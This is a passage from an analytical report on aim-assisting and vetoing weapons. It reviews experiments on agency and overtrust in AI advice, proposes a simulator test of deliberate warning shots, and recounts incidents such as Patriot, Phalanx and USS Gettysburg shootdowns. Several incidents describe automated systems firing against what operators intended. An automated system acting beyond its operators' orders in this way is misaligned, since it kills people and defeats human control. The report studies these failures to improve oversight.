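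Arkin's design offers a partial safeguard. The people who write each rule take responsibility for it, and operators must acknowledge in writing any changes made to the permanent rules since their training. Galliott and Scholz would publish the code and data so that outsiders could test them, although attackers could study them too.

A list of protected sites compiled in good faith can also be wrong. In 2026, a missile killed at least 165 schoolgirls in Minab, Iran. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* cites reports that US investigators blamed outdated data that identified the school as a military base. A list drawn from the same data would have repeated the mistake. A weapon that could recognise a school or children by sight might have caught the mistake, so there is good reason to keep the check independent of the planners' records.

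### Whether a veto is safer than a power to fire

The case for these weapons depends heavily on the claim that wrongly blocking a shot is less harmful than wrongly firing one. A machine with the power to fire will kill a farmer it mistakes for a fighter. If it has only a veto, the worst it can do by misidentifying a fighter is block the shot, and a person can then look again. A hacker who takes over the veto can disable the gun but can't make it shoot by itself, as researchers found when they broke into TrackingPoint's rifle.

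This argument is strongest for a planned attack on a building, which a commander can check and order again the next day. It is weaker once a missile is in the air, because a missile that abandons its target still has to land somewhere, so Galliott and Scholz's fail-safe instruction would have to specify a safe place.

The asymmetry also weakens when someone can die because the weapon doesn't fire. Arkin and colleagues point out that a robot doesn't need to defend itself, so it can accept its own destruction to spare civilians. A refusal therefore does less harm, unless the robot is protecting soldiers. Al-Ali proposes a similar veto for a gun carried by a person, who may die if it doesn't fire. An override helps only if it is fast enough. An attacker running from 100 metres away arrives in about 15 seconds, which may be less time than two people need to read the warnings and enter their codes.

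A veto can also block a mild use of force and leave only harsher ones. Suppose a soldier at a checkpoint wants to fire a warning shot into the road ahead of a car with a child in the back. A rifle that locks whenever it detects a child near the line of fire would block the shot. If the car keeps coming, the soldier may turn to a heavier weapon that has no veto, which would put the child in more danger than the warning shot. The patented less-lethal limiter described earlier has a similar problem, because it would block a shot into the ground beside a person.

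To permit a warning shot, the veto would have to account for where the round will land, where it might ricochet, and who is nearby. On the MK 48, a veto could check the shot against the aim point the operator entered. An ordinary rifle has no such input, so a veto would have to infer from the direction of the barrel whether the soldier meant to warn a driver or to kill.

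## Experiments on assisted aiming and on overriding a machine

An override control lets an operator miss on purpose only if the operator notices that the machine is about to do something else, decides to overrule it, and acts before the shot. Researchers have studied parts of this process, mostly using computer mice, pictures and survey questions rather than guns.

### Sense of control under assistance

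*I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) tested how much a computer can help before people stop feeling that an action is their own. Twenty-four people used a mouse to hit one of two targets as quickly and accurately as they could. An algorithm pulled the pointer toward the nearest target, much as aim steering pulls a barrel toward a locked target. The researchers compared three strengths of pull with no pull. At the strongest, the pointer kept moving to the target even if the user stopped moving the mouse.

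The researchers measured the sense of control indirectly. People tend to perceive the delay between a deliberate action and its result as shorter than it is, but the delay tends to feel longer when something else moves their finger. In this experiment, each hit set off a beep after 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds, and the participant estimated the delay. Lower estimates suggest a stronger sense of control.

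| Assistance | Average error in the estimated delay |
|---|---|
| None | −16.8 milliseconds |
| Mild | −16.3 milliseconds |
| Medium | +9.9 milliseconds |
| High | +4.5 milliseconds |

The sense of control hardly changed with mild help, dropped between mild and medium, and showed no significant change after that, although the researchers had expected a gradual decline. The drop of about 26 milliseconds is small compared with the standard deviations, which range from 71 to 86 milliseconds. Four settings are too few to show exactly where the threshold lies, and it might differ for another kind of assistance.

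Participants' comments suggested that they noticed even the mild help but still felt in control. That is useful for a shooter who wants to hit the target, but it could be a problem for one who wants to miss, because a lightly steered rifle might move a warning shot toward a person while the shooter still felt responsible for the aim. The experiment didn't test this. Everyone was trying to hit a target, and the researchers chose a task in which the computer was very unlikely to mistake the user's intention. They suggested studying such mistakes later, including how long people take to recover their sense of control.

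The way people give a command also matters. In another experiment by the same team, 18 people set off a beep by pressing a key or tapping their own arm. The perceived delay shrank by 109 milliseconds with the arm tap and by 43 with the key. Pulling a trigger and tapping a touchscreen might also feel different to a gunner, but this experiment tested neither.

*Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research*, a later abstract by Coyle, draws heavily on the 2012 paper, so it isn't independent confirmation. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a review of the field, distinguishes indirect measures like this one from asking people whether they were in control. A test of aiming systems should use both and also record where the barrel went, since a shooter's sense of control can differ from their actual control.

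### Deferring to a machine's advice

People may give in to a machine even when they notice that it disagrees with them. In Holbrook, Holman and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), participants played the part of a drone operator after the researchers reminded them that errors could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with each image marked as containing either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to recall which mark it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. The participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

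When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers 58.3% of the time in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3% in the second (423 people). Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. They would probably have done better by ignoring the robot. The robot's appearance made little difference. Even when its verdict appeared only in a text box, people reversed 65.1% of the answers it disagreed with.

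Uncertainty partly explains these results. In the first experiment, people who gave in had rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. Time pressure doesn't explain the results, because the image stayed on the screen for as long as the participant wanted.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but the participants had some reason to defer, because they didn't know that the advice was random and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. A gunner firing a warning shot may be unsure what the target is but knows whether the shot is supposed to hit it, so a machine's disagreement gives no reason to doubt that. These experiments may therefore overstate how readily gunners would give up a deliberate miss, provided they noticed the machine was changing it.

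Experts also defer to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem reliable, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A soldier who has watched a sight correct a hundred shots at drones has a similar reason to trust it.

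### Experience with AI and military training

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) examined whether familiarity with AI changes how much people rely on it. About 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as tail shape, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, that was right or wrong at random.

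People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A short introduction to a smart sight might therefore make soldiers rely on it more, before further experience makes them more selective. But the survey compared different people at one time instead of following the same people as they learned. It also counted good and bad changes of mind together, so a lower figure isn't necessarily better.

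Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the rates estimated by a statistical model were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, AI background and practice scores.

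These rates are not directly comparable with the much higher rates in the drone experiments, because they were counted differently. Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds in which the robot disagreed with the participant. The aircraft rates include cases in which wrong advice matched an answer that was already wrong, so the participant had nothing to reverse. If both groups were as accurate in the main task as in practice (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), cadets gave in to about 11% of the wrong advice that contradicted their answers, and the public to about 35%. Participants could also check the answer for themselves in the aircraft task, but not in the drone task.

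The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they said testing was still under way. The description made almost no difference to the public. Giving weight to testing is sensible if the tests covered the job at hand.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and took the survey three years later than the public did. They were also volunteers who earned a little course credit, and they had not yet served as officers.

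The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but this figure is hard to interpret. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. The analysis covers 516, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI confirmed the cadet's answer. Because the researchers defined following advice as switching to match it, they may have counted a cadet who was right from the start as rejecting correct advice.

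People defer to human advisers too. In Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues' *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 cadets changed their answer, 49% of those with the robot and 48% of those with the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

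This suggests replacing a machine's recommendation with a colleague's wouldn't make a gunner more independent. But the researchers didn't ask a comparison group to answer repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because they thought about the question again.

In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues analysed results from 36 trained, active-duty operators who searched sonar images of the seabed while staying awake for more than 24 hours. Software highlighted possible threats but missed some and raised false alarms. As the operators grew tired, their accuracy with the software held steady, but they trusted it less and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right.

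A tired operator may therefore see as well as before but be worse at judging when to trust their own view over the machine's output. The experiment can't show whether the software kept accuracy up, because the only session without the software took place while the operators were still alert.

A machine's good record can make its rare errors harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Crews' trust in the Patriot missile system has raised a similar concern. If an aiming system almost always does what its user wants, the user will have had little practice overruling it by the time they first want to fire a warning shot.

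### Army experiments with rifle sights

US Army researchers have studied how software can help soldiers find targets. Graybeal, then a psychologist at an Army research centre, found that visual cues substantially helped soldiers search scenes, but less so when the cues were placed imprecisely. Gardony, Whitig and Okano used virtual reality to test displays that rated a possible threat and showed the software's uncertainty. Participants seemed to rely on the ratings more when targets were far away and hard to see. This is reasonable if the software detects targets better than the soldier does, but it also means that people rely more on the ratings when they are harder to check.

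Those displays give the soldier information about the target. To protect a deliberate miss, the machine also has to get information from the soldier. *Intelligent squad weapon* (2019) argued that soldiers need a way to give feedback to the AI in their weapon sights. In *Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems*, Tweedell describes how the Army Research Laboratory tried to get information from the way soldiers already handle their rifles, so that they don't have to do anything extra.

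Soldiers aimed at human-shaped targets while motion sensors recorded the rifle's movements. Software classified each movement as raising the weapon, holding a steady aim, moving between targets, tracking a target, firing, or none of these. It worked in real time and was 95% accurate. Tweedell doesn't say how many soldiers took part. If errors were independent, the software would correctly label a whole sequence of four movements about 81% of the time.

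The researchers borrowed the idea from studies of eye movements, since a rifle, like an eye, can rest on an object, follow it or jump to another. They classified the rifle's movement, not the soldier's gaze. Tweedell lists eye tracking as a next step.

The 95% figure measures how well software recognises a soldier's actions with a rifle, not the intent behind them. A soldier preparing a warning shot raises the rifle, holds it steady and fires, just like a soldier preparing to kill. The categories don't include a deliberate miss, so even perfect classification wouldn't identify one. Tweedell notes that soldiers can correct for wind by hand or by intuition, so aiming to one side on a windy day could be either a correction or a deliberate miss. The system would still have to weigh these explanations, as in the earlier Bayesian example.

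Gaze might help indicate a shooter's intent, because a shooter who plans to hit the ground beside a person may look at the ground first. But people also look away from a target to check for bystanders. *Movement Sensing Opportunities for Monitoring Dynamic Cognitive States* reviews efforts to detect stress, workload and uncertainty from the way people move. A sight that detected hesitation could withhold its aim correction and prompt the soldier to indicate what they wanted, but hesitation alone doesn't show whether the soldier wants to hit, miss or stop.

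Tweedell also outlines a study of trigger gating, in which the researchers would vary how precise the aim must be before the weapon fires and measure the effect on performance. In the planned display, a green crosshair means the shot will hit the centre of the target, and a red one means it will miss. A soldier firing a warning shot would want a red crosshair, but the plan doesn't include warning shots. Adding them would take little more than a new instruction to some of the soldiers.

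### Overriding in time

In the advice experiments, the machine waited for the person's final answer, and participants could overrule it by repeating their first answer. An operator can similarly prevent a turret's shot by doing nothing, if the turret is designed to hold fire without approval. But someone using a rifle that steers its own aim has to notice the correction and counter it, perhaps within a fraction of a second.

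Kahn and colleagues point out that they tested only one kind of automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice. They couldn't test the other kind, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no alert. The second kind is closer to what happens when a rifle moves a shot without telling the shooter.

In research on automated driving, "takeover time" is how long a driver needs to respond when the car signals them to take control. A steered rifle may give no such signal, so its user has to detect the problem and complete the override before the gun fires. The chance of success therefore depends on how the user's response time compares with the time left before the shot.

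The response times in the table are invented. With a clear alarm, the operator responds in 0.4 seconds on average (standard deviation 0.1). Without one, the operator has to notice a small movement of the barrel and responds in 1 second on average (standard deviation 0.25).

| Time from the start of the correction to the shot | Overrides in time with an alarm | Overrides in time without an alarm |
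|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 2% | Less than 0.1% |
| 0.4 seconds | 50% | 1% |
| 0.6 seconds | 98% | 5% |
| 1 second | Almost 100% | 50% |
| 1.5 seconds | Almost 100% | 98% |

An alarm makes the biggest difference when the gun fires between about 0.4 and 1 second after the correction starts. At 0.2 seconds, even an alarm almost never helps.

These figures assume that everyone tries to override. In Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment, people kept their own answer in about 42% of disagreements. If 42% of operators tried to overrule a wrong correction and half of those acted in time, they would stop only about 21% of the wrong shots. Gunners who meant to miss might try more often, but they wouldn't act any faster.

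For very quick shots, the shooter has to decide whether to accept a correction before it begins. That favours a rifle that steers only when the shooter asks for help over one that steers unless the shooter objects.

### An experiment with deliberate misses

None of these studies asked shooters to miss on purpose with a weapon that corrected their aim. An experiment could do this without live ammunition. In *Examining cognition in action*, soldiers fired laser-equipped imitation M4 rifles at projected scenes while a simulator recorded their accuracy and response times. Researchers could add aim correction to such a simulator by having its software move the calculated point of impact.

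Each soldier would use five versions of the rifle, in an order that varied from one soldier to the next.

| Version | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rifle | How often warning shots hit by mistake without assistance |
| Trigger gating | How often the rifle blocks a warning shot, or fires as the aim crosses the target |
| Steering that is always on | How often steering turns a warning shot into a hit |
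| Steering that the soldier can switch off | Whether soldiers remember to switch it off, and do so in time |
| Steering with a warning-shot mode | Whether an explicit mode is safer than an ordinary rifle |

Before each shot, the soldier would hear an instruction over a headset to hit the target, fire a warning shot or hold fire, so the researchers would always know what the soldier intended. Most instructions would be to hit, because a soldier who expected to fire a warning shot every time would be unusually alert to the problem. Each instruction to fire a warning shot would specify how far off to aim, such as 1 metre to the left of the target's centre.

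The standard Army silhouette is 49.5 centimetres wide, so its edge is about 25 centimetres from the centre. If the machine had 80% control of the aim, a perfectly aimed warning shot would land 20 centimetres from the centre and count as a hit. With 50% control, it would land 50 centimetres from the centre and miss.

On some trials, the instruction would change from "hit" to "warn" or "hold fire" between 0.2 and 2 seconds before the rifle was due to fire. Response times measured in these trials would replace the invented ones in the earlier table. Half of these trials could include a signal that the machine was about to move the aim. To test whether people notice a changed shot, the soldier would say after each shot where they thought the round had gone and whether they or the machine had put it there.

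The test should also include fatigue. *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* describes an experiment at an Army firing range that compared a tiring attention task with a control condition, a 49-minute documentary about trains. Researchers could use the same comparison to see whether tired soldiers forget to change modes more often.

The experiment would need many shots. Suppose that 40 soldiers each fired ten warning shots with each version, mixed in with 90 other trials. That makes 500 trials per soldier, spread over several sessions, and 400 warning shots for each version. But shots by the same person tend to resemble one another. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the 400 shots would provide about as much information as

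400 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 211

independent ones. Even if none of them hit the silhouette, the true rate of accidental hits could still be as high as 1.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The experiment could therefore reveal that a type of steering often defeats warning shots, but it couldn't certify that a rifle is safe to fire near people.

A simulator also leaves out fear and recoil. If only the software moves the shot, the soldier doesn't feel the barrel move either. That feeling might alert a soldier to the correction, so researchers should repeat the test with a motorised stock before drawing conclusions about real weapons that have one.

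## Incidents and service records of systems that acted against their operators

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence about real weapons comes from accident investigations. In most of the accidents below, the operators wanted to destroy one object and the weapon struck another. In one, they may have wanted only to get ready to fire. None involved a warning shot that a machine turned into a hit. Two aircraft systems are also useful comparisons because they take control from a pilot and their service records differ sharply.

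### Patriot's automatic mode

The US Army's ground-based Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it holds fire until an operator authorises an engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the system's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and the radar picture is more ambiguous. Early studies found the automatic mode too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it coped badly with unusual situations, and the Army at first told crews not to use it.

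That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army had good reason to use the mode against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to handle each step of an engagement. But Hawley writes that success led to complacency, and that he argued for more caution in 1992 without effect. Once a crew had switched the mode on, they could also do little to influence an engagement except stop it.

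### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The system checked the track with IFF (identification friend or foe), which sends a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but it received no answer. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

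The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) states that the Patriot crew launched the missile and had about one minute to decide. This official summary doesn't support popular accounts, which often treat the case as a machine firing by itself. It uses the word "autonomously" to describe the battery's communications. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The summary doesn't name the firing mode.

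The crew intended to destroy what they believed was a missile about to kill them. They could have prevented the accident by waiting, because the Tornado's flight path was changing and the system would probably have reclassified it. But waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had also focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

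The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, which makes it hard to call the accident either a human error or a system fault. The Patriot computer used very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, based on the many types in use worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery could not try a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF because nobody had loaded the codes. The Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that an American investigation likewise concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense".

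### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted every target checked again before Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but, according to Hawley, had the launchers put on standby. The system could still process targets automatically, but it couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April 2003, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. Two batteries told a command centre that a missile was incoming. Hawley writes that the tactical director, the officer in charge there, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher engaged the track. The missiles destroyed an F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

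The same order had a different effect in each mode:

| Battery's mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers made ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | No launch until an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch at a track the system has classed as a missile, unless an operator halts it |

The official summary of the investigation partly supports Hawley's account. As quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, it states that the command centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", and that two interceptors were then launched. This matches Hawley's description of an order about the launchers' readiness setting off the shot. But the summary also states that the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that they wanted to fire.

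The evidence for the mechanism is therefore stronger than the evidence that nobody meant to fire, which comes mainly from Hawley. He is a well-placed witness because he led the Army's later work on the vigilance of Patriot operators, but he isn't sure whether the tactical director was unaware that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

Firing took two separate actions, selecting automatic mode and readying the launchers, as the safety standards require for a hazardous function. But these happened at different times and places, so the person who took the second action may not have known it was the last step before firing. The standards' rules on displaying modes address this confusion only if whoever gives the order can see the display. It would have been safer for automatic mode to also require a separate authorisation to fire once the launchers were ready, so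 that readying them had the same effect in both modes.

The crew could still have aborted the interceptors in flight. An Army board decided there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the crew ever knew they had engaged an aircraft. When an interceptor neared the place where the ballistic missile should have been, it switched on its own seeker, which found the F/A-18 instead. The crew had never selected the aircraft as a target, so they had little reason to cancel the shot.

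The findings took more than 20 months to come out. A US Central Command spokeswoman then said that "no disciplinary action was warranted" (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

### Changes to Patriot after 2003

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. This settled who had override authority, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get permission. In his view, the decision took Patriot out of combat. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

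The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also found that identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as in many earlier exercises, and that a battery could be "very much alone" because air defence systems shared so little information. The board recommended more operator oversight and control, with changes to software, displays and training. In a third incident, the pilot of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

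Hawley is less confident that oversight would help. People are bad at watching a system for hours and then stepping in correctly within a minute, and he argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic. The Army's lessons from the war support his concern about training. For 12 years, Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to track aircraft had declined, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

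The Army later added checks on decisions to fire and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the test script. He also warned that operators can make the opposite error, trusting the system too little and interfering so much that a mass missile attack overwhelms them. More operator control would make another shootdown like that of the F/A-18 less likely, but only a crew with enough practice could use it without letting real missiles through.

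### Failure rates and case reports

The Patriot cases are unusual because investigators also counted successful engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of engagements, which Hawley gives as two out of 11. The other nine engagements were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had stopped eight of them, based on good evidence, and had probably stopped the ninth.

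Dividing the same two losses by the coalition's 41,000 flights gives a rate of about 1 in 20,000. The 18% is the share of Patriot engagements that were mistakes, while the smaller figure is the share of flights lost to those mistakes. The two differ so much because there were over 4,500 friendly flights for each enemy missile. A system that mistook one flight in 4,500 for a missile would produce about as many false missiles as there were real ones.

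Neither figure is a good forecast. Even if the 11 engagements were a fair sample of all Patriot engagements, two failures would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%, at 95% confidence. A war with working IFF, more missiles or fewer aircraft would also have a different rate.

Most accident reports can establish that a particular sequence of orders, modes and faults is possible, but not how likely it is, because nobody investigates the engagements in which the same confusion did no harm. Knowing that the sequence is possible may still be enough to justify a design change.

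### Phalanx ship guns

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. Its radar follows both the target and the outgoing bullets, and the system adjusts its aim to bring them together. In automatic mode, it can find, track and fire at a target without further commands, but an operator can order it to hold fire.

On 10 October 1989, the crew of the US Navy cargo ship El Paso used a Phalanx gun to shoot down a target drone in an exercise off the US East Coast. According to the usual account, the gun hit the drone, then fired at it again as it fell toward the sea. Some rounds struck the bridge of another ship, USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer.

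The crew had succeeded in shooting the drone down, but the gun continued to treat it as a threat as it fell. This resembles the intent problem, because the system's goal was right at first and became wrong once the crew had achieved their purpose. The renewed firing suggests that the gun was in automatic mode, but the usual account doesn't confirm this or explain why nobody stopped the gun.

An operator would have had little time to stop the gun manually. Early versions fired about 3,000 rounds a minute, or 50 a second. If the operator took one second to react to another, unexpected burst, the gun would already have fired about 50 rounds. Blocking fire in the direction of Iwo Jima before the exercise would have protected the ship without relying on anyone's reactions.

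During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips meant to confuse an incoming missile's radar. A Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett, operating in automatic target-acquisition mode, locked onto the chaff and fired, and some of the rounds hit Missouri. The gun worked as designed, but it had no means of identifying a friendly ship's decoy.

On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx gun. Both crew members ejected and survived. Accounts differ on whether the gun locked onto the aircraft from the start or locked onto the target first and then followed the tow cable to the aircraft.

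Investigators blamed the timing of the order to fire, which Yūgiri's gunnery officer gave before the A-6 was out of the gun's range. The gun's design made this human error dangerous because the gun couldn't distinguish a target from the aircraft towing it. The aircrew's safety depended on the officer waiting long enough. Unlike the El Paso crew, who had already achieved their aim, the Japanese crew wanted the gun to fire, but at the towed target.

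### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg was helping to defend the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Early on 22 December, local time, Gettysburg fired a missile at an F/A-18 Super Hornet that was about to land on the carrier. The jet's two crew members saw the missile turn toward them and ejected just before it hit. Gettysburg then fired at another Super Hornet, but the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet.

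Gettysburg's crew thought they were shooting at anti-ship cruise missiles. The ship's equipment had given the captain a false picture, and his crew didn't correct it. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* both report that investigators held the captain responsible for deciding to fire. None of the published accounts says which mode Aegis, the ship's combat system, was in. Since the Navy attributes the shots to the captain's decision, the system doesn't appear to have fired against its operator's orders.

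The investigation describes failures of both kinds at almost every stage.

| Stage | Equipment | People |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the jets | IFF failed intermittently, and the Link 16 data network had lost service for about three hours that evening | The watch didn't know that IFF wasn't working and believed that all friendly aircraft had landed |
| Understanding the wider situation | An early-warning aircraft had radar problems, and Gettysburg had reduced its own radar coverage so that a helicopter could land | Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had no part in planning that day's strikes |
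| Deciding to fire | The ship's systems had misidentified friendly jets | The captain decided to fire, and his team didn't challenge him forcefully enough |
| Stopping | The published accounts report no equipment fault | Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored |

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises human factors: poor cohesion, too little joint training and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser. That summary is incomplete, because another captain could have faced the same misleading display. The War Zone quotes one Navy officer who said the IFF problem also affected other kinds of ship, and another who said the service had since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

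Investigators also found that the crew had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense. This looks like the automation bias that researchers have measured in the laboratory, but poor reporting also contributed. Crew members had seen IFF fail repeatedly, but nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command, so the watch trusted a system that others on the ship had reason to distrust.

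The crew of Gettysburg had several ways to stop an engagement, including orders to break off, hold fire or cease fire, but a loss of awareness delayed their use. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain, an officer supervising the watch, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. Government Executive had described a similar loss of awareness among Patriot crews two decades earlier.

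Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. in the Navy's standard time. No order given after that radio call could have saved the first jet. An order within about a minute might have prevented the shot at the second jet, but an order after five minutes could only have protected aircraft the ship hadn't yet fired at, including at least a third Super Hornet it had also targeted.

When commanders reassigned strike aircraft to defend the group earlier that evening, the captain had called his superiors to express concern. The Navy still found his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and relieved him in January 2025. The admiral in charge of US naval forces in Europe and Africa also accepted some blame, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group. The Navy withheld much of the report, including many of its conclusions, so outsiders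 can't fully check how it divided responsibility.

### Friendly fire in 2026

Two friendly-fire cases from the 2026 war with Iran might eventually add evidence about modes and overrides, but neither has so far. On 2 March, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter of shooting them down. The difference matters because a pilot has to decide to fire a missile, while a battery in automatic mode may fire without anyone making that decision.

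On 4 December, a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary finding reported in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that a full investigation is under way. The official statements don't mention the weapon's mode or any attempt to stop the shot.

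Toropin also reports that the Pentagon will now say "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire". The term fits the Tornado, which the Patriot crew selected by mistake. It fits the F/A-18 of 2003 less well, because the batteries were engaging a missile that didn't exist and nobody had targeted the jet. Describing such incidents as targeting errors could draw attention away from a confusing mode or a control that didn't work.

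### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Since 2014, some of the US Air Force's F-16s have carried a system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Pilots can fly into the ground after passing out in a hard turn, losing their sense of direction or concentrating on a target for too long. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. At the last moment, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot.

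Its designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not impede, avoid collisions", which put the system's purpose, preventing crashes, last. Pulling up earlier would leave a wider margin for error, but it would also interrupt low flying and diving attacks, and pilots would be tempted to switch the system off. The designers therefore made it wait until a pilot in control would almost certainly have acted already.

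Doing no harm means that the system must not create a new danger. It monitors the data it depends on and doesn't intervene if they are unreliable. The pilot is then no worse off than in an F-16 without the system, provided that the pilot hasn't come to rely on it. The pilot can also use the control stick to override a recovery.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at more than eight times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet and passed the speed of sound while his instructor told him over the radio to recover. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System began to pull it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. That count is good evidence that the system works when a pilot can't act, but it doesn't show how often the system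 has pulled up when a pilot didn't want it to.

### MCAS

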